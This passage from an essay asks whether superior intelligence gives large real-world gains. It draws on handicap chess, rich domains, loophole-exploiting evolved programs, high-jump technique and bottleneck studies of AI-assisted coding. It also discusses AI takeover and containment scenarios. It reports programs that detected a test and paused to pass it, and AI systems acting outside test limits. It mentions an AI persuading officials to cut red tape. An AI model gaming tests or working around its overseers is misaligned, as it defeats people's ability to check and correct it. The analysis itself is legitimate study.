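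We should expect moderate scores if a job requires many different abilities. Suppose that skill at running a company is the sum of ten equally important, unrelated traits, and the test measures one of them. The best person in a million, at about 4.9 standard deviations above average in overall skill, would typically be only 4.9/√10 ≈ 1.5 above average on each trait. With 30 traits, it would be about 0.9, close to what Swedish executives score. So the scores could look unremarkable even if companies chose the best person in a million and intelligence mattered as much as any other trait.

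In the same model, an agent that was average on nine of the ten traits but ten standard deviations above average on the tenth would have an overall skill of 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, making it better at the job than all but about one person in 1,300. This assumes that the tenth trait keeps helping at the same rate far beyond the human range. Barak and Edelman expect that it doesn't, and, as with ordinary jobs, we can't tell from human scores whether they are right.

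Kosoy makes a related objection, that people with similar test scores can have very different talents, such as charisma or military genius. Barak grants that leaders have talent but thinks it depends heavily on the situation, citing Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT, another computer company he ran. Kosoy answers that one could say the same of a brilliant mathematician who proved one theorem and made little progress on another, and that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results.

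AI's advantages would probably also extend beyond what an intelligence test measures. The executives' interview scores suggest that dealing with people matters a great deal, and AI has already been more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. In 2022, Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, and gave the example of trying to persuade a dog to give up a bone. The persuasion experiments came later and are evidence against this view, at least for human listeners in short conversations.

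### How much is a queen worth?

Even a much better player can lose by starting too far behind. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested how far behind is too far by playing Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of its pieces removed before the game. titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, so from an equal start the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million. Under the usual count (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

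| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's extra material | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| Rook | 15% | about 2% |
| Knight | 8% | none, in a few games |

With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish easily by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the standard piece values, the two sides started with 39 and 30 points. If both lose all their knights and bishops, they have 27 and 18, so the advantage grows from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

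Extra resources help less than they appear to if a player can't use them in time. When Stockfish played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and played about 30 more before winning one. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it usually stays in its corner until late in the game. During the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had lost most of the advantage before the extra rook came into play.

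Extra pieces are worth less to weaker players. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a strong master, 600 to a player rated about 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. An eight-year-old loses pieces so often that one more makes little difference. Skill and resources therefore don't simply add up, because the value of resources depends on skill.

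titotal draws a lesson about conflict between people and AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster, who can't expect to win. titotal's answer is that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that people who discovered a dangerous AI early might have a much greater advantage than that.

This shows that superior skill doesn't always win, but how much extra material the weaker player needs depends on how the stronger player uses its skill. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will reply as well as possible, which is a poor assumption when it starts far behind and needs the opponent to make mistakes. In the LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a commenter argued that this explains the result, and that programs designed for strong but imperfect human opponents do extremely well despite a very large disadvantage.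 A player there with an online rating of about 2100 had beaten Stockfish on the first try when it lacked a rook, but described losing badly to a version of Leela that lacked its queen.

Leela's other results support this. According to Leela Chess Zero, a person playing games of a few minutes needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even when Leela starts without its queen. titotal, who is more than a thousand rating points weaker than that, beat Stockfish nine times in ten. The comparison isn't exact, because fast games hurt people more than programs, but much of the difference must come from Leela's training for this kind of game.

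The distinction is the same as in rock-paper-scissors, where choosing moves by rolling a die guarantees an even result on average, but a player who predicts the opponent's habits wins more. Among the strongest players, exploiting opponents' mistakes may also leave more room for progress than perfecting one's own play. The Leela project expects its programs to improve much faster at handicap chess than is possible in standard chess.

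titotal's caveats about the real world cut both ways. Secret information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. But people could start with overwhelming military force, and an AI would at first depend on them for electricity and hardware. Chess is a poor guide to how quickly such a balance could change, because a player can gain a new piece only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board. A company or an army that starts with very little can raise money and recruit allies.

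## Tasks without a fixed list of moves

The rules of chess list everything a player may do. Nobody has such a list for a company looking for customers, or even for two people playing tic-tac-toe in a room, since either of them could talk, cough or spill a drink on the board. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, makes this distinction in *Logical game*. A logical game is a thought experiment in which the board and its players are the whole universe and the rules are the laws of physics. Players of logical chess can only move pieces, while players of real-world chess could also bribe or drug their opponent, or rearrange the board when the opponent looks away.

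Under the rules of tic-tac-toe, a player can't do better than a draw against a careful opponent. When the game is played in person, X could distract O just when O needs to block, or offer O money to lose. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, which Yudkowsky wrote for, adds that the draw is the limit only while the player is restricted to moves on the board. A machine that could reach the internet might pay a bystander to punch its opponent in the face.

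The economist Leonid Hurwicz drew a similar distinction for laws and markets. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture, used the term "true game" for one that includes every feasible strategy, legal or illegal. Let *L* be the strategies that the rules allow, *T* everything a player could actually do, and *V* the best score available against a given opponent. Since *T* contains all of *L*,

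*V*(*T*) ≥ *V*(*L*).

The skill ceiling in the room is therefore at least as high as on the board, and may be higher. But the opponent has extra moves too. A careful player can always guarantee a draw in the logical game, but not if the opponent can drug them. Solving the board game therefore doesn't tell you the best or worst result a player could get in the room.

### Rich domains

In *Rich domain*, Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich* relative to human intelligence to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, it has so many strategies, with so little pattern among them, that people can't find all the best ones. Second, people's knowledge of how it works doesn't let them easily prove that some event can't happen or that some goal can't be reached.

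Logical chess isn't rich, because the rules make some limits easy to prove even though nobody can search the whole game. For example, a player with only a king and a bishop can't checkmate a lone king, however clever the player is. By contrast, a machine with three unlabelled buttons offers few options, but someone who doesn't know how it works can't prove what the buttons won't do.

Yudkowsky orders his examples from narrow to rich: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. He ranks tic-tac-toe played in a room above Go as an abstract game, presumably because the room contains people. The order is a judgement, since nobody has a way to measure richness.

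A richer task can also help the weaker side, which is more likely to have some knowledge or option that the stronger side lacks. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess master turns down a mediocre amateur's offer to become his partner. He grants that the amateur must know many things that he himself doesn't, but not about chess, whose possibilities are endless but "not as wide as the Earth". Ball makes a similar point about the hidden knowledge inside companies.

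Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives Yudkowsky's general claim that nearly every real problem is rich, or could be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many others. Its examples from real-world chess include choosing a move likely to fool this particular opponent, bribing the referee, and tampering with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A player might even get what they wanted from winning in some other way.

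The claim also has a more precise version, since "almost all" is vague. It says that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence could use strategies they can't foresee, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only reports which mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms. This is a rule of caution about whether people can foresee a strategy, and it doesn't estimate how much the strategy would gain.

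### The tic-tac-toe memory bomb

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest between students' programs at the end of a 1997 graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. The programs played a version of tic-tac-toe that needed five in a row, on a board with no edges. Most programs searched ahead through possible moves. One entry was a neural network evolved by repeatedly copying networks, changing them at random and selecting those that won most.

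The network output its move as board coordinates, and its design allowed extremely large ones. Networks that immediately output a very distant square began to win a lot. Their opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

Suppose the distant square were a million columns and a million rows away. A program that stores every square in between would need space for 10¹² squares. At one byte each, that is a terabyte, tens of thousands of times the memory of an ordinary 1997 computer. A program that stores only the marked squares would need one more entry.

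The distant move is almost useless in the logical version of this game, because the mark has no others nearby to form a line with and the opponent gets a free turn. In the actual contest, it beat skilful play. Even an opponent that had completely solved the logical game would have lost if it stored the board in the wrong way.

The contest shows that a move with no value in the formal game can decide the real one. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence helps a player find such moves, because the network had no information about its opponents' memory and the trick came from blind trial and error. It also doesn't show how often such moves exist, since Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. They do think that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected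 for. More recently, AI developers reported that some of their systems had acted outside the intended limits of tests in 2026.

### Moves that don't help

Yudkowsky supports his claim by observing that everything interacts with everything else, so a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. But an influence is useful only if an agent can control its effect. Moving a 100-gram pebble ten metres closer to the Moon for a year would shift the Moon by less than a millionth of the width of a proton. Arbital concedes that this effect doesn't seem usefully controllable. Small influences can grow in a chaotic system like the weather, but an agent can't use them to choose an outcome unless it can predict their effects.

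Other unusual moves raise the score without doing anything useful. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved design for a lens system that scored twice as well as the best designs from another method. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The formal task allowed designs that were not usable in the real world, where nobody would build such a lens.

Elaborate plans are also compound tasks. Suppose that paying a bystander to punch the opponent takes five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The plan then works one time in 32. An agent that could try 100 independent plans like this would have a 96% chance that at least one worked, so having many poor options can be very useful. However, this assumes that failures have no consequences. If the opponent calls the police after the first attempt, the other 99 plans are of little use.

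Some moves are illegal, and other people may stop them. According to Global News, a player at a regional chess championship in Russia allegedly put mercury on a rival's board in August 2024. A surveillance camera filmed her, and the Russian Chess Federation suspended her.

Hurwicz considers the legal rules successfully enforced when people find illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. Whether they do depends partly on skill. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, and getting caught cheating costs 9. If the chance of getting caught is *c*, cheating earns on average

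(1 − *c*) − 9*c* = 1 − 10*c*,

which is positive only when *c* is below 10%. Someone who gets caught 30% of the time loses 2 points per attempt on average. A better cheat who gets caught 5% of the time gains 0.5. Enforcement that makes the room behave like the logical game for ordinary people can therefore fail against a more capable agent. The organizers could deter the better cheat by raising the cost of getting caught above 19, but only if the cheat cares about the penalty.

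### Making the room behave like the board

Referees, exam invigilators and auditors try to limit people to a fixed set of permitted moves, but their success varies widely, even in sport. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, contrasts games like chess, whose rules specify every permissible move, with physical team sports. A forbidden chess move is void, but a foul in football really happens, and the referee can punish it only after noticing it. Whether officials can eliminate cheating is therefore a question of fact, and MacRae argues that they can't, so cheaters sometimes win. The baseball player Rogers Hornsby claimed that someone cheated in every one of the 2,259 major-league games he played in.

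Technology can close particular gaps. MacRae gives the example of sprinting, where equipment now detects false starts so reliably that a runner effectively can't make one unnoticed. But a footballer who pretends to have been tripped still benefits from the referee's limited view.

Chess isn't a logical game either once people play it. Players can cheat, and FIDE (2025), the international chess federation, announced its disciplinary commission's final decision in one such case. Players can also gain an advantage by coordinating their results, without making a forbidden move. Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, tested whether Soviet players agreed to draw with one another to save their effort for foreign opponents. Soviet players won all five Candidates tournaments in the study, which helped decide who would challenge for the world title. In Moul and Nye's simulations, such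 a sweep had a 60% chance with collusion and a 25% chance without it. If the tournaments were independent and equally hard, collusion would have raised the chance of winning each one from about 76% to about 90%. This statistical evidence doesn't prove that anyone made an agreement, but it suggests that coordination outside the games helped Soviet players a great deal without anyone playing better chess.

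The referee may also be corrupt, and so may whoever supervises the referee. Hurwicz considered this old problem of who guards the guardians and concluded from everyday observation that the situation is "not so bad". Some rules need no guardian. For example, spikes at a car-park exit slash the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way. Some judges and officials are honest and can keep the people below them honest too. He thought people enforce many rules substantially, though not perfectly. This helps the skeptic, because an unusual strategy has to get past these safeguards as well as work in principle.

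Closing one loophole can reveal another, however. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers in Lehman and colleagues' collection, studied programs that copied themselves, and wanted to stop them evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying while it ran. When he varied the inputs, they did the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. In another case from the collection, physicists worked with an evolutionary program that found low-energy arrangements of carbon by putting all the atoms in the same place. After they corrected their model, the program broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

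Games also differ from most work in why they have rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could get the ball into the hole more efficiently by dropping it in by hand, but then they wouldn't be playing golf. An employer who wants a result has no reason to require a less efficient method. Work has rules too, such as safety laws and professional codes, but they usually exist to protect people and leave many methods open. A new method is therefore more likely to count as an improvement at work than in a game. Game rules often leave room for new methods too, as when Tetris players began drumming their fingers on the back of the controller.

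### When nobody can prove a limit

A domain is rich partly because people can't easily prove what is impossible in it. But a missing proof isn't evidence that there is no limit, because in most real situations people would fail to find a proof whether or not a limit existed. Chess has a limit that nobody has found. Similarly, a bank can't prove that nobody could ever talk a particular guard into opening the vault, but the vault might still stay shut for a century.

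A missing proof matters more for safety, which was Yudkowsky's purpose, than for estimating typical gains. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent has a winning trick nobody has foreseen. If a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, that adds at most 0.0005 to the agent's average score at tic-tac-toe. The same chance of an accident that kills a million people means 1,000 deaths on average. People who build a container for a dangerous machine should therefore worry about a limit they can't prove, but estimating how much a more capable agent would typically gain requires evidence that useful extra moves exist.

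Yudkowsky's distinction does show that solving the formal version of a task doesn't limit how well the real one can be done. Even if doctors diagnosed patients from case files as well as possible, a better diagnostician might still do better with the patient in the room, by noticing something that nobody had written down. A skeptic who thinks the same limit applies to the real task would have to show that such extra options don't exist, don't help or are always blocked by the people whose job is to stop them. Showing this is fairly easy for a supervised spelling test and much harder for a business negotiation.

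## Goals can have more or less room than their tasks

A company that negotiates with a supplier wants cheap parts, and bargaining well is only one way to get them. The company can also find another supplier, make the parts itself, or redesign the product so that it no longer needs them. Step 3 of the skeptical argument, the claim that how well an agent does its tasks determines what it can achieve, leaves out these alternatives.

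*Task-level headroom* is the room to do a given task better while the task stays as defined. *Goal-level headroom* is the room to reach the underlying goal better by any means, including replacing the task. A plan is a set of steps that leads to the goal, and a task is one step of one plan. Let *V*(*p*) be the best result that plan *p* can give if someone does every step as well as possible. The best possible result for the goal is the maximum over all plans:

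*G* = max *V*(*p*).

Suppose people now follow plan *p*₀ and get a result *g*. Their goal-level headroom is

*G* − *g* = [*V*(*p*₀) − *g*] + [*G* − *V*(*p*₀)].

The first bracket is what people could gain by doing their present tasks better, and the second is what they could gain by switching to the best plan. If they already do every present task as well as possible, the first bracket is zero, but the second can be any size.

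Suppose the company pays £100 a part and the supplier would never accept less than £98. Perfect bargaining would save £2 a part. If a redesigned product did the same job with a £40 part, the company's goal-level headroom would be at least £60, even though its negotiators are almost perfect. If no arrangement is cheaper than buying the current part at £98, the headroom is £2.

A task can also have far more room than the goal it serves. Computers can work out π to trillions of decimal places, which nobody could do by hand. But ten places are enough to calculate the circumference of a circle the size of the Earth to within a millimetre, so an engineer gains nothing from the rest.

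Nobody can list every plan for a real goal, so *G* is usually unknown. Finding a better plan proves there was room, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there was none.

### What is a fork for?

Grace's fork, which may already be 95% as good as a fork can be, has little task-level headroom. If the goal is to carry food from plate to mouth, there is little goal-level headroom either, because most diners already do this easily. Cutting the food into small pieces or putting it in a sandwich would help them very little. But someone whose hands shake might gain a lot from a utensil that steadies itself. If the goal is a good meal, most of the room for improvement is in the food.

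Each time you ask what a goal is for, you tend to reach a broader goal that has more room for improvement and depends less on the fork. A skeptic can fairly object that this argument is too easy, because every task serves some distant goal that nobody has perfected, such as a long and happy life. Comparing a task with its goal is useful only if the two are close enough that whoever pays for the task would accept another way of reaching the goal. A restaurant that buys forks might accept a cheaper utensil that its customers liked, but not something that helped them live longer.

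### A new way over the bar

High jumpers have a goal that is easy to measure, and they replaced a method that experts thought was worked out. *The Evolution of High Jumping Technique* (Dapena, 2002) explains that jumpers can't change the peak height of their centre of mass after takeoff, but they can raise some parts of the body by lowering others. A better position in the air therefore lets them clear a higher bar with the same leap.

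By the early 1950s the standard method was the straddle, in which the jumper crosses the bar face-down. Vladimir Dyachkov, the Soviet national coach, studied films of the best jumpers for years and combined improvements that others had used only one or two at a time. By the mid-1960s, coaches agreed on the right technique, which included a fast, low run-up, an upward swing of both arms and a kick with a straight leading leg. Valeriy Brumel, a Soviet jumper, raised the world record six times between 1961 and 1963, and it then stood for eight years.

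Meanwhile, several jumpers independently invented another method, in which they ran up in a curve and went over the bar on their backs. New foam-rubber mats made the landing much safer. Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic high jump this way, and the method became known as the Fosbury flop.

| Year | World record | Jumper | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.28 m | Valeriy Brumel | Straddle |
| 1973 | 2.30 m | Dwight Stones | Flop (its first world record) |
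| 1978 | 2.34 m | Vladimir Yashchenko | Straddle (its last world record) |
| 1993 | 2.45 m | Javier Sotomayor | Flop |

The day after Fosbury's win, nearly every high jumper in the world tried the flop. Most failed because they kept the double arm swing and the straight leading leg, which they thought any good jump needed. Those movements rotate the body the wrong way for a face-up crossing. Jumpers who had never mastered the straight leg, and had struggled with the straddle, learned the flop with little trouble. So the best way to do a step depends on the plan, and people can perfect a step that a better plan doesn't use.

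Dapena gives reasons not to credit the flop with all 17 centimetres between Brumel's record and Sotomayor's. The flop clears the bar 5–7 centimetres more effectively than the straddle, but its weaker arm and leg movements leave the centre of mass lower at takeoff by about the same amount. Some athletes get more lift from the flop's faster run-up, and others from the straddle's stronger swing. Dapena thinks that both methods should still be in use, and that the straddle disappeared because the flop is much easier to learn. Nobody knows how high straddlers would jump now if they had kept improving.

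The case shows that a method can seem fully developed while an alternative that is at least as good for many people goes unused. It is weaker evidence that greater intelligence would have found the alternative sooner. Before foam mats, landing on one's back was dangerous, and Fosbury's imitators copied his curved run-up without knowing whether or why it helped.

The rules also limited which methods jumpers could use. In 1957 Yuri Stepanov set a high jump world record in a shoe with a very thick sole, and the sport's governing body soon limited soles to 13 millimetres. An employer who wanted something from the far side of a two-metre bar wouldn't be bound by the sport's rules and could walk around it.

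### More copies, hidden knowledge and cloud laws

On his blog, Noahpinion, Noah Smith describes three ways AI could make the economy much more productive without being much more intelligent than a person.

One way to make more progress on a goal is to run more copies of a program. The number of people depends on birth rates, which nobody knows how to raise much, but a company can add machine workers by building data centres. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. If a program translates only as well as a competent person, running 10,000 copies won't improve any single translation. But people could then read many documents that nobody would have paid to have translated, so the goal of making documents readable in other languages has plenty of room even if the task of translating each one has none. Copies help less when the goal needs one outstanding result.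 For example, if 10,000 copies of a chess program all choose the same bad move, they do no better than one copy.

The next is to collect knowledge that nobody has written down, which Ball treats as an obstacle to a superintelligence. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does this, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among employees who may not notice they use them. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, have built up similar tricks over four decades. Smith suggests their American competitors could record their own workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and let AI propose small changes to test.

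This would depend on handling a lot of data quickly rather than on brilliance. But the American workers don't yet know the Chinese tricks, so recordings of their work would not reveal them. The AI would have to rediscover the tricks by running trials. If a plant can run two trials a week, it can run about 100 a year, however many ideas the AI has.

The last is to use patterns too complex for people to state. Researchers looked for the principles behind human language for decades with little success. Then language models learned to write fluently, although nobody can write down the rules they follow. Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws" and wonders whether economies, politics, air turbulence and plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) follow them too. He thinks this would refute Chollet's view that people with good tools can match AI, because people have to put what they notice into words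 to work together, and that may be impossible with these patterns.

But language is only one example, and an unusually favourable one, because people have written down an enormous amount of it. This method probably does need greater intelligence, too. If intelligence means extracting information from data, as Smith suggests, a machine that found a cloud law in data where every group of people had failed to find one would be more intelligent than those groups.

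### When one step sets the pace

A goal can also have much less room than the tasks that serve it. A *bottleneck* is the step that limits the whole, so that improving the other steps changes little. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and people now call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the time goes on steps that you can make *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

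1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*].

| Share of the time you can speed up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

Suppose a contract takes ten days to draft and ten days to get signed. Even instant drafting would only cut the total from 20 days to ten. If drafting took 90% of the time, faster drafting could make the whole process at most ten times as fast.

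The formula assumes that the steps stay the same, but people can rearrange them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe Paul A. David's analysis of how factories adopted electricity. Owners who switched to electric power gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and electricity had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Electrification gives some support to both sides. There was a great deal of room for improvement in the goal, but using it required new buildings, new ways of organizing and training workers, and experiments across many industries.

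### Writing software and shipping it

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has already greatly sped up its first step, writing code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table adds up the three tools' effects.

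| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves.

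Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs together. They chose the model's two parameters to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If one stage produces *A* times as much and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

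(0.75 · *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the output of one stage raises the next stage's by 43%, and even unlimited output raises it by only 59%. If you repeat the calculation through all five later stages, unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9%. Demirer and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified. The agents did better than it predicts because they also help with later stages, so the researchers think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of the work.

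A release isn't the final goal either, since somebody has to want the software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But new apps together collected about as many user ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads didn't rise to match on the Android and Chrome stores, which report them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no more time and attention for new apps. If attention is the limit, a better app mostly takes users from other apps, as in other contests.

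Delay may also explain some of the gap. Quartz (2026) points out that code written now may ship months later, and that agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, and the share that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a more cautious factor of 1.46 to AI. Developers gained about 12% when they started using it, and more as they kept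 using it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found large increases in pull requests, but Demirer and colleagues found that most of the remaining gain disappeared between pull requests and releases. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure releases, sales or the value of the added code. It shows that the company produced many more pull requests without an obvious fall in quality, but not how much customers gained.

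At the same company, AI took over much of the work at a bottleneck, code review. Pull requests grew faster than the number of people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less when they did review. The steady rate of reversals suggests that quality didn't suddenly fall, but it doesn't count defects that nobody has noticed yet. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

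### Power, intelligence and the next bottleneck

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power matters more than intelligence and comes mostly from technology. Grace's comparison of Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today, helps illustrate this view. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from institutions that help millions of people work together. Grace reckons that someone twice as clever as Bob gets only a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good.

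The same reasoning applies to large projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about 100,000 people several years even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, worked on it. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person to outdo a whole society. This argument is persuasive for a single machine but much less so for many. If Smith is right about copies, a company could run 100,000 copies of a machine, and they could share what they learn more easily than people do. Grace also expects AI systems to be good at absorbing information and coordinating, but notes that people may deny them the rights and positions that make a clever person powerful.

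Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as safety, to hold AI back too. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes on the road can kill people, whereas AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. Another example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in old records but couldn't help find new cases.

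The AI Futures Project replies that a capable enough AI could work on the other bottlenecks too, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. It also argues that learning from the world doesn't have to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so it concludes that self-driving cars took decades because machines learned inefficiently. It adds that people can adopt AI before their institutions do. Hospitals still lacked good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions.

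The driving example is good evidence that the two decades weren't inevitable, though a teenager starts with about 16 years of experience of how people and objects move. The sepsis tool also partly supports the AI Futures Project's case, because a more careful designer could have noticed the flaw without a hospital trial. The argument about red tape is weaker. AI has been persuasive in experiments, but officials can refuse, and they may trust an AI less if it has a stake in the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would also see some of these delays as protection, since they don't want experiments on people to grow rapidly.

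### What thinking can hurry

Bottlenecks differ in how far a more capable agent can loosen them.

| What holds up the goal | What a more capable agent could do |
|---|---|
| Calculating, designing or writing | Do the work itself, often much faster |
| Checking | Do much of it, if people can trust the checks |
| Unwritten knowledge | Infer some of it from records, but learn the rest only with access to the workplace |
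| Experiments | Choose fewer and better ones |
| Slow physical or biological processes | Little, unless it can find a quicker substitute |
| Permission | Make a stronger case, which others may still reject |
| Other people's attention | Win a larger share of it, but hardly increase the total |

Experiments fall in the middle. Suppose one of 1,000 possible recipes for a material works, and testing a recipe takes a month. Testing them one at a time in random order takes about 500 months on average. If better theory rules out 90% of the recipes, the average falls to about 50 months. If instead each test can check half the remaining recipes at once, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Without information from elsewhere, nobody can guarantee success with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests. Thinking can cut the work from decades to ten months, but it can't cut it to an afternoon unless the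 tests get faster.

Drug trials are harder to shorten. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. Researchers can sometimes switch to a plan that uses a quicker sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks. But they first have to know that the sign predicts survival, which they usually learn from trials that ran the full five years. Even then, the regulator may insist on waiting for the survival results.
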